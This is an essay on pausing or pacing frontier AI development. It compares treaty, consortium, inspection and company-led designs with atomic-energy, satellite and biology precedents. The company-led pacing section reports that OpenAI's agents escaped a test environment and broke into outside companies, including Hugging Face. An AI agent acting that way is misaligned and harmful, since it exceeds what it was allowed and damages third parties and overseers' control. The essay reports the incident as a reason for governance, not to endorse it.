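The United States and China could each keep their own laboratories and open them to the other's inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a version in which inspectors from both countries could walk around frontier AI companies and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. This access would probably let them verify detailed limits, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

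Each government would still decide what its own laboratories may do within the common limits. Under the MIRI treaty, by contrast, a Chinese inspector could refuse an American training run before it began. Here, the inspector could only report a violation, and Beijing would then have to decide how to respond. Both sides may find this limited power easier to accept, but inspectors would still see much commercially and militarily valuable work. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1987, when they agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026). Those inspectors could count weapons without learning how to build them, whereas someone who reads a laboratory's code may learn how to build its AI systems.

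*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) outlines a possible timeline for such an agreement. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Both declare their computing power, train only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. Safety research continues on both sides during the pause. Computing power also keeps growing, so a party that starts cheating late in the pause could surpass the most advanced permitted AI in less time than one that starts early. According to Semafor, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also supports a temporary US–China pause on frontier research in its *AI 2040: Plan A*.

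Other designs give allies a larger role. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that each country regulate its own developers and that an international agency certify the national regulators. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips. A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies could carry out the frontier training runs. Belfield expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one controlled by a large technology company or a single state. Access to chips is the main reward for joining, so a country that learns to make its own would have much less reason to join.

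The Oxford blueprint would add a project that neither superpower controls. Its authors put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. They argue that countries outside the two leaders must otherwise choose between depending on foreign models, which the supplier can cut off, and using less AI and falling behind. A partnership would pool three resources:

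- **Computing power.** The European Union plans five "Gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips. That is about the number that Fithian thinks trained GPT-6 Astra.
- **Researchers.** Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.
- **Data.** Members would share specialised datasets and the cost of having experts label them.

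The money is harder to find. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster of chips behind it will cost over $20 billion. The hope is to spend less by choosing promising methods instead of matching the leaders' scale. The blueprint cites the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier on smaller budgets.

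The blueprint's purpose fits poorly with a pause. A new frontier laboratory would add one more competitor before the pause began, and the pause would then stop it from catching up. Governments that had paid for it would probably demand permission to continue, or at least a say in who received it. But a pause that authorised only American and Chinese sites would lock in the dependence that the blueprint is meant to end.

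### Pacing led by companies

A company can slow its own research without asking a government, but it has little reason to do so if its rivals continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would do better by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme from 2023, tries to solve this problem with a shared trigger for pausing. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops certain research and development, and the other developers receive a warning and stop related work. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards and resume only under set conditions.

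The idea gained support after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Days later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work so that society could prepare for new abilities.

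In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose sequel rejected a pause. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, developers would coordinate their progress, and governments would then seek wider cooperation. Developers would coordinate through checkpoints, levels of AI ability at which they check that their safeguards are adequate. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

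An evaluator inside a company can see a model months before the public does, but this access does not give the evaluator the right to stop it. Few organisations have the skill and trust needed to evaluate models. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, participants discussed METR's near-monopoly on trust and the small budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing office. One of them, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, doubted that anyone can measure where the frontier is. If he is right, companies could disagree about whether they had reached a checkpoint. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a standards body, which could help by giving every developer the same tests.

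Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI put some of these commitments in writing in the White House Accord of 29 September, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force and sets no limit on training, so a company could honour all of it and still train the largest model it can afford.

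Investors have also paid in advance for rapid progress. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, so a long pause would leave the company paying for chips it could not use for training. It could use some of them to serve customers, but it would still lose any revenue it had expected from selling better models.

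Competition law also makes joint pauses harder. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay better products can look like an agreement to limit output. A safety motive does not automatically excuse such a promise. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Companies reduce the legal risk if each announces its own rule and follows it whatever the others do, but then each again fears being the only one to stop. Congress could remove the conflict by exempting safety agreements or by ordering the pause itself.

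AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours starting with such an order. The simplest of its four options is a temporary legal ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power for inference. Inspectors would then not have to judge the purpose of each training run, but the rule would stop companies from training models for safety research.

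### One research request under six arrangements

Suppose a team has invented an interpretability method, a way to see what a network is doing internally. The method changes training so that different parts of the network handle different concepts, and the team wants to know whether it still works in a large model. The team can't test this on existing models because their developers trained them in the usual way. It therefore plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3. With 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run would last about five weeks.

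| Arrangement | Who decides | What they check | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MAGIC** | The consortium, which alone may do the run | Whether the experiment fits its safety mandate | The consortium vets it before sharing anything |
| **MIRI treaty** | The treaty's agency, subject to an American or Chinese veto, and inspectors from both countries | Size, code, data and training techniques | The agency can demand the model and review restricted findings |
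| **Network of laboratories** | A member laboratory, under the joint rules | Whether the run meets those rules | Other members can examine and repeat it |
| **Scientific preserve** | The site's international managers | Whether the chips run the declared workload | Participants can see the research |
| **Parallel projects** | The team's own government or project | Whether code, logs and chip records respect the common limits | Foreign inspectors see the work, and the project keeps the model |
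| **Company-led pacing** | The company's managers | Whatever the company's rules and evaluators cover | The company decides whether to publish |

Under MAGIC, the team would have to persuade the consortium to do the experiment for it, or else join the consortium's staff. The consortium's "compute bank" would let outsiders study models under supervision, but a run of this size exceeds the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training by outsiders. If the method worked and also made training more efficient, the consortium might keep it secret.

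Under the MIRI treaty, the team's run is three times the size limit, so the agency's director would have to classify it as a safety evaluation or as otherwise safe, without an objection from either council member. The training technique is also new, so the agency would have to add it to the approved list. The team could avoid needing an exemption by shrinking the run to a third of its size, but it would still need approval for the technique. A method that made models both easier to understand and cheaper to train could fall under the research ban, even if the team cared only about understanding them.

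A network or a preserve would suit this experiment better, because other researchers could check whether the method works. But the managers of a preserve would face a harder choice if they learned halfway through that the method also saved a great deal of computation. Hiding the finding would break the promise of openness, while publishing it would help anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model. Parallel projects have a similar problem, because foreign inspectors who read the code will remember what they learned.

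Under company-led pacing, the run would probably attract little attention. It is more than 400 times smaller than the illustrative run of five months on 100,000 chips, so it would not advance the frontier, and Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work anyway. A university team with enough money could do the same experiment without an on-site evaluator. The experiment also would not need special permission under MacAskill's much larger monopoly project, because his ban starts at 10²⁷ FLOP.

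## Earlier monopolies in atomic energy and communications satellites

Governments tried to monopolise strategic technologies before MAGIC and GUARD were proposed. In 1946 the United States proposed an international monopoly on dangerous atomic work and created a national one. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill takes as his model.

### The Atomic Development Authority

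In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency. Their leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations.

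The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, a simpler plan in which countries would keep their own atomic industries, promise not to build bombs and admit inspectors. A reactor that generates power can also produce plutonium for a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what its operator intended. Inspectors would also have to cover every stage from the mine to the weapon and know as much as the people they were checking, since they could hardly look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of.

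The consultants worried even more about the people involved. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would question employees of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, which the host country would resent. Talented scientists would not want a job that was only policing. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a reason to start its own secret programme.

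The consultants proposed barring countries from the dangerous activities altogether. Only the Authority would be allowed to mine uranium, enrich it, run reactors that made plutonium or do research on atomic explosives. A country that opened a uranium mine would be in violation whatever it planned to do with the ore. Inspectors would still be necessary, but they would no longer have to prove intent. A compute threshold has the same advantage, because a training run above it breaks the rule whether the developer wants a weapon or a medical tool.

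Countries and companies would keep the safer work, under licence where necessary. They could use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually generate about half of all atomic power. Their power reactors would use "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed nobody could turn into a bomb without a major technical effort. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) states that such denaturing is not technically possible, so the consultants had classed some dangerous reactors as safe. They expected the classification to change as knowledge improved, and wanted the Authority to keep revising it.

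The consultants wanted the Authority to study atomic explosives, even though its purpose was to prevent atomic war. Someone might discover a bomb that used other materials, and the Authority had to know first so that it could extend its controls. A ban on the research would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone ignorant of the danger, while national research would revive the rivalry between countries. The consultants also expected development work to attract better staff than inspection alone.

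The same reasoning supports letting an authorised body continue research during an AI pause, since inspectors who know only existing methods may miss a cheaper route to a forbidden model. But the risks of the research differ, because researchers have to build a more capable model to observe it, while physicists can learn a good deal about explosives from calculations and small experiments.

The Authority would also have been much more open than MAGIC. Barnard and colleagues wanted outside experts to take part even in the dangerous work, and expected atomic secrecy to end once the plan was fully in operation. They could accept this openness because a country that knew how to make a bomb would still need uranium and enormous plants. In AI, however, a published discovery can reduce how much computing a violator needs.

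### Plants spread among countries

If all the Authority's plants were in one country, that country's government could seize them and start making bombs. The Authority would have no army able to stop it, and United Nations guards would be little more than a token force. The consultants therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that no nation had a decisive share. If one government seized the facilities on its territory, this would alarm the others, who could then take over the facilities on theirs. The Authority would also keep its stocks small and design its plants to be hard to convert.

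Spreading atomic plants among several countries would deter any one of them from seizing a plant, because the others could rearm at about the same time. A country with no plants would be less protected, since it would have to rely on the others to respond. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, thought a country might make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. That would have given the others some time to react.

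An international AI project could spread its data centres in the same way, as MacAskill proposes. If one country seized the data centres on its territory, the others could match it only if they could run the latest model without its help, but giving each of them a complete copy of the model would make theft easier. A few months' lead could also matter more than it did in 1946 if a model could speed up the development of its successor.

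### The veto and the order of disarmament

Baruch was a financier whom President Truman had chosen partly because Congress trusted him. In June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the core of the consultants' proposal and asked for the Authority to have the "sole and exclusive right" to research atomic explosives. Baruch also demanded swift punishment for violators. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such punishment, so he wanted to remove their veto in atomic matters.

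Delegates received the speech warmly but privately called the clause removing the veto "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The Soviet Union had few friends at the United Nations, and without a veto it could not stop the others from voting to punish it. Acheson and other critics thought the dispute was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the rest could go to war whatever the Council's rules were. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto mattered little strategically. But Baruch had told the American public that removing it was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

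The order of disarmament was a more serious problem. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working, but one of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn about Soviet resources and then abandon the process with its bombs intact. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made a similar complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and was being asked to show both at once.

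This problem predated Baruch. The consultants had already told Americans that they would keep a favourable position if the plan collapsed partway through, which could not have reassured Moscow. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could verify that others were complying.

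In December 1946, ten members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a rejection. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

A fairer order might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have satisfied the United States without exposing secrets that the Soviet Union considered vital to its survival. By the middle of 1946, American officials had largely given up hope of an agreement, and both sides were negotiating mostly for propaganda. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, may not have thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Historians still know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, so it is uncertain how the Soviet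 Union would have responded to a better offer.

An AI treaty would face a similar problem over which side acts first. If Chinese data centres had to open to inspectors before American companies stopped training, China would give up information while the United States kept its lead. If the companies had to stop first, the United States would be relying on China's promise to admit inspectors. The two sides could exchange smaller concessions, but each would still have to judge what the other could do after quitting partway through.

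Most of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list make AI harder to monopolise than atomic energy. Private companies lead AI development, much of the knowledge is public, and the technology is already valuable to many industries, whereas uranium had few commercial uses in 1946. AI also has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful, while extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. More encouragingly, today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and their economic systems are less opposed.

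In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects national programmes but has no monopoly on dangerous work. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that such limited enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That seems right, but the agency also achieved much less than a monopoly was meant to. It could not disarm the states that already had bombs, and the number of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

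### The US Atomic Energy Commission

While the United Nations was debating the Baruch Plan, Congress created a monopoly inside the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 transferred the wartime bomb programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned all fissile material in the country and every plant that could make it in significant quantities. It also controlled weapons research and could keep atomic information secret even when a private scientist had discovered it.

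The president appointed the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission with the Senate's consent, and a joint committee of Congress supervised them. Lilienthal became the first chairman. Contractors did most of the commission's work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. A legal monopoly can therefore include several organisations, provided that one authority owns the materials and decides what those organisations may do.

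The monopoly removed competition between American companies but not between countries. The act ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, a wartime partner, which then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. After the Soviet test of 1949, the commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, and most of the commissioners opposed a rush to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1952 the commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, in California, after the physicist Edward Teller and his supporters complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly.

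Congress opened civilian atomic power to private companies in 1954, as other countries were developing reactors and American electricity companies wanted to build their own. Companies could own reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, but the government owned the fuel until the law changed in 1964. Weapons work remained a state monopoly. The commission now had to promote the new industry and also decide whether each reactor was safe enough to build.

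These two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers found too little evidence that Fermi 1, an experimental reactor planned near Detroit, could operate there without endangering the public. The commission withheld their report and approved construction. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without serious harm to the public. In 1965 the commission also decided not to publish an updated study of reactor accidents, whose worst cases were more severe than those in the original study. The public did not see the documents until 1973.

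By then, critics inside and outside the commission were also challenging its assurances about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reactor development and the weapons laboratories to a separate energy agency. The split removed the formal conflict, although critics have since accused the regulator of being too close to the industry.

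The commission's history is evidence against a central idea of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which argued that the same people should develop atomic energy and control it, because regulators who did no research would fall behind. The commission had that expertise, but it also had a reason to play down dangers that might slow the industry. Miotti's version of MAGIC, which combines research with policing, has the same weakness. A separate regulator could avoid it by hiring experienced researchers and giving them access to the laboratory, without making them responsible for the laboratory's success.

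In 1946 the American state already owned the bomb programme, and it later opened part of it to business. A government that wanted a similar monopoly on AI would start without that ownership, because companies now own the leading models, the laboratories and most of the chips. It would have to take the restricted research away from them, pay them to do it or forbid it.

### Intelsat

Intelsat worked much better, but its monopoly was narrower. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a worldwide satellite network with other countries. President Kennedy wanted a success in the space race and influence in developing countries. His officials also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise create its own monopoly and serve only rich countries. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat under a temporary agreement,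 with COMSAT as its manager.

Each Intelsat member's voting power depended on how much it was expected to use the network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

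The temporary agreement ruled out separate regional networks but did not restrict research, and armed forces kept their own satellites. Intelsat bought its technology from competing companies, and members had free access to its inventions and technical data, so they could learn from the common project and later build rivals to it. European governments had considered threatening to build a competing network straight away, but they lacked the technology.

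Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had secured a fast start and early control by promising to renegotiate the terms later. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the US share of the votes could not exceed 40%, and COMSAT was to hand over management by 1979. Members could also set up separate networks if they followed an agreed procedure.

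The Soviet Union launched a small rival to Intelsat, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat then faced competition from domestic networks in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The cables, which its monopoly did not cover, took much of its telephone business. Because Intelsat could not charge different prices in different countries, competition in rich countries forced it to lower its prices everywhere. The end of the Cold War also removed much of Washington's political interest in Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

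Telephone customers mostly benefited when the monopoly ended. But if an AI monopoly existed to prevent a catastrophe, competitors using a different technology could defeat its purpose. The temporary agreement carries a similar risk, because the members who wait for better terms may later ask for their own laboratories.

Forethought still considers Intelsat a promising model for AGI, partly because the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip manufacturers cannot currently replace, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips. This puts allies in a stronger position to demand a share of control. But AI would have greater military value than communications satellites, which makes both the United States and its rivals less likely to accept limits.

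### A research monopoly without a race

All three arrangements relied on things that were scarce and hard to hide. Bomb makers needed uranium and large plants, and a satellite network needed rockets. Advanced chips could be the equivalent for AI, but only while developers need large numbers of them. The United States also had a clear lead in each case when it made its offer. That lead helped it persuade its allies to join Intelsat but made the Soviet Union suspicious of the Baruch Plan.

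None of the three was a research monopoly operating during a general pause. The proposed Atomic Development Authority came closest, because it would have studied atomic explosives while every country gave up that research, but it was never created. The Atomic Energy Commission held a monopoly on weapons research in the United States, but during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Intelsat was set up to build a satellite network quickly, and anyone could still do research.

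There may be no better precedent than these monopolies. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Nobody therefore knows whether an authorised body would stay cautious for years once its members had no rival to fear, or whether countries that had stopped their own research would keep trusting its results.

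## Earlier pauses and restrictions in biology

Biologists and governments have halted or confined dangerous research several times while letting some of it continue. In the 1970s any American university with a suitable laboratory could join recombinant DNA research under common rules. Between 2014 and 2017 the US government paused work that makes certain viruses more dangerous, then exempted individual projects. Only two laboratories in the world may hold the smallpox virus.

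### Recombinant DNA and local committees

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could take up such DNA and copy it. The method needed little equipment. It worried some of the people who used it because the usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. If a strain carrying a toxin gene or part of a tumour virus infected a laboratory worker, it might spread to other people.

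Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey tumour virus when he met a small group of colleagues at MIT in April 1974. In July they published a letter in *Science* asking for a moratorium on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

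Biologists could comply with the moratorium more easily than AI companies could comply with a pause today. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the letter promised an international conference within months to decide what should happen next. Nobody yet sold products made with the method, although Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast in February 1975. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), published that June, reported their conclusion that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched their estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976.

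The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which meant ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks and filtered air. They also required weakened bacteria for many experiments. One strain needed nutrients that the human gut does not supply, and bile killed it. For some experiments, a team with a better-sealed laboratory could use a less weakened strain. NIH prohibited six kinds of experiment, including the cloning of genes for powerful toxins.

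A national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised NIH on the rules and on difficult cases. Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee to check that the laboratory, staff and procedures suited the experiment. From 1978, NIH left more approvals to these local committees and required them to include outsiders. Many laboratories could therefore work at once and repeat each other's experiments. However, most committee members were judging their own colleagues, and the guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, although companies generally followed them.

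NIH soon relaxed the rules. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments and lowered the containment level for others. A year later most work with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could take place at P1, and by 1982 NIH no longer prohibited any experiment outright. Part of the evidence came from a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in infectious disease judged that K-12 was too weak to become an epidemic pathogen. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the danger directly. Their team put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. In this form the viral DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself, and in most tests it infected no mice.

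Rowe and Martin had to use a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, a former biological weapons centre, because the rules classed their experiment as highly dangerous. Some of the evidence for loosening the restrictions came from restricted research at an authorised site, which is a good argument for allowing such sites during an AI pause. But Rowe and Martin could use a mouse virus that does not make people ill, so an escape would have done little harm. K-12 also stayed much the same from year to year, and results from one laboratory held for the others. AI researchers can experiment on small models, but a larger one may behave differently, and developers replace their models every few months.

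The scientists at Asilomar had not consulted the people who lived near their laboratories. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work in the city, which it later extended. The city manager appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a heating-oil dealer. The board spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the work proceed with a few more precautions than NIH required. In February the council made the recommendations law, including for companies that the federal guidelines did not bind.

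The halt lasted seven months, and Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. The board's work suggests that laypeople can judge a technical risk if they have time and can question experts who disagree. Its decision also settled the matter locally, which the scientists' assurances had failed to do. A city could not do the same for AI, because Cambridge residents were accepting a danger that would have reached them first, while people who live near a data centre cannot consent for everyone a model might harm.

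The system of local committees still exists. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, strengthens the local committees and removes paperwork for low-risk research. Institutions would have to promise in writing to comply, and NIH would approve each promise for four years at a time.

### The gain-of-function pause

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism to give it new or stronger traits. Most of this work is uncontroversial, but the disputed experiments make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can recognise threatening mutations before they appear in nature. In two studies published in 2012, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could travel through the air between ferrets, whose airways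 resemble human airways. According to the Congressional Research Service, researchers in the field voluntarily suspended such work in 2012 and 2013 after a public outcry.

In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the US government imposed a pause on some research involving influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) barred new funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The head of the agency funding a project could grant an exception if the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

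Officials had trouble identifying the right projects. They expected the pause to affect about 18, but had to write again to everyone who had received a letter to clarify that it did not cover certain virus samples, according to the minutes of the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB 2014). The pause also covered work meant to protect people from disease. Kanta Subbarao, a government virologist, told the board that it would stop her work on a small-animal model for MERS (KPBS 2014). Scientists had no rodents in which to test MERS drugs, so she wanted to create a form of the virus that made mice sicker, which the pause forbade.

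By December 2017 the U.S. government had paused 21 projects and exempted 10 of them, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The New York Times reported in *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted* that five of the exempted projects concerned influenza and five concerned MERS. The exemptions allowed useful work to continue, but the official who granted them ran the agency that had chosen to fund it.

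NIH ended the pause that month, when its parent department, Health and Human Services, introduced a permanent review. A department-level group would apply eight criteria to proposals that might create or use an enhanced virus capable of causing a pandemic. One criterion required that no safer method could answer the scientific question equally well. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that this was too easy to satisfy. If a scientist asks whether a particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can give a certain answer, even if the answer is of little use. An AI developer could likewise ask how a particular larger model would behave, and then claim that only training it could provide the answer.

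NIH had referred only four projects to the group by July 2025, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Researchers changed three of them to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. The number may be low because few proposals were dangerous enough to qualify, but NIH itself decided which ones to refer, and applicants could avoid the review by removing the risky part. These four cases don't show whether the system deterred dangerous experiments or overlooked them.

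Experts also disagree about what the research achieved. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight were evenly split over whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. In the literature it reviewed, GAO found no accident or outbreak that had definitely resulted from the research, but one expert believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Health agencies sent details of their risk reviews to other government bodies but did not publish them, so outsiders had little reason to be reassured.

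In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy, one day before rules written under his predecessor were due to take effect. In his executive order, he told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the rules. They missed the deadline (Reason, 2025). Meanwhile, NIH suspended more than 40 grants and flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis grants among those suspended. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions included essential public health research.

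The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which arrived more than ten months late, bans federal funding for experiments that seek, or run a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes that could seriously harm society. These include making a pathogen more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. No research in this category is exempt, but officials may weigh medical benefits when they decide whether an experiment belongs in it.

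If a project might produce one of these outcomes, a single independent body must first advise whether it falls under the ban. This normally takes up to 90 days, or 30 in an emergency. Each institution also needs a local review committee. Researchers who find that their work may have come under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to create the independent body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Projects that NIH suspended in 2025 must wait until the new system is ready, as Cobb explained in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

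The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the policy's case-by-case review because no list can anticipate every dangerous experiment. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps prevent and treat illness, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A broad definition covers more dangerous work, but the tuberculosis grants suggest that it can also cover a lot of other research.

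The US government could halt this research by withholding money because many of the scientists depended on federal funding. The 2014 pause even forced Fouchier in Rotterdam to put approved flu studies on hold. But it did not bind privately funded laboratories, and the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. Frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, so withholding public funds would barely affect them. To pause their work, governments would need a law that applied to the research itself.

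### Two repositories for smallpox

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, after a vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO). In the mid-1970s, about 75 laboratories held variola, the virus that causes smallpox. WHO asked them to destroy their stocks or transfer them to a few secure sites.

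In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, fell ill with smallpox. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory and died on 11 September, the last person known to have died of the disease. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably reached her through a duct, but a court later acquitted the university of safety violations, and the route remains uncertain. WHO had already declined to make the laboratory a permanent site, and the laboratory's head, Henry Bedson, was trying to finish his research before it closed at the end of the year. Closing laboratories left fewer places from which the virus could escape, but the deadline may have encouraged hurried work in this one. AI developers might also rush if they knew when a pause would start.

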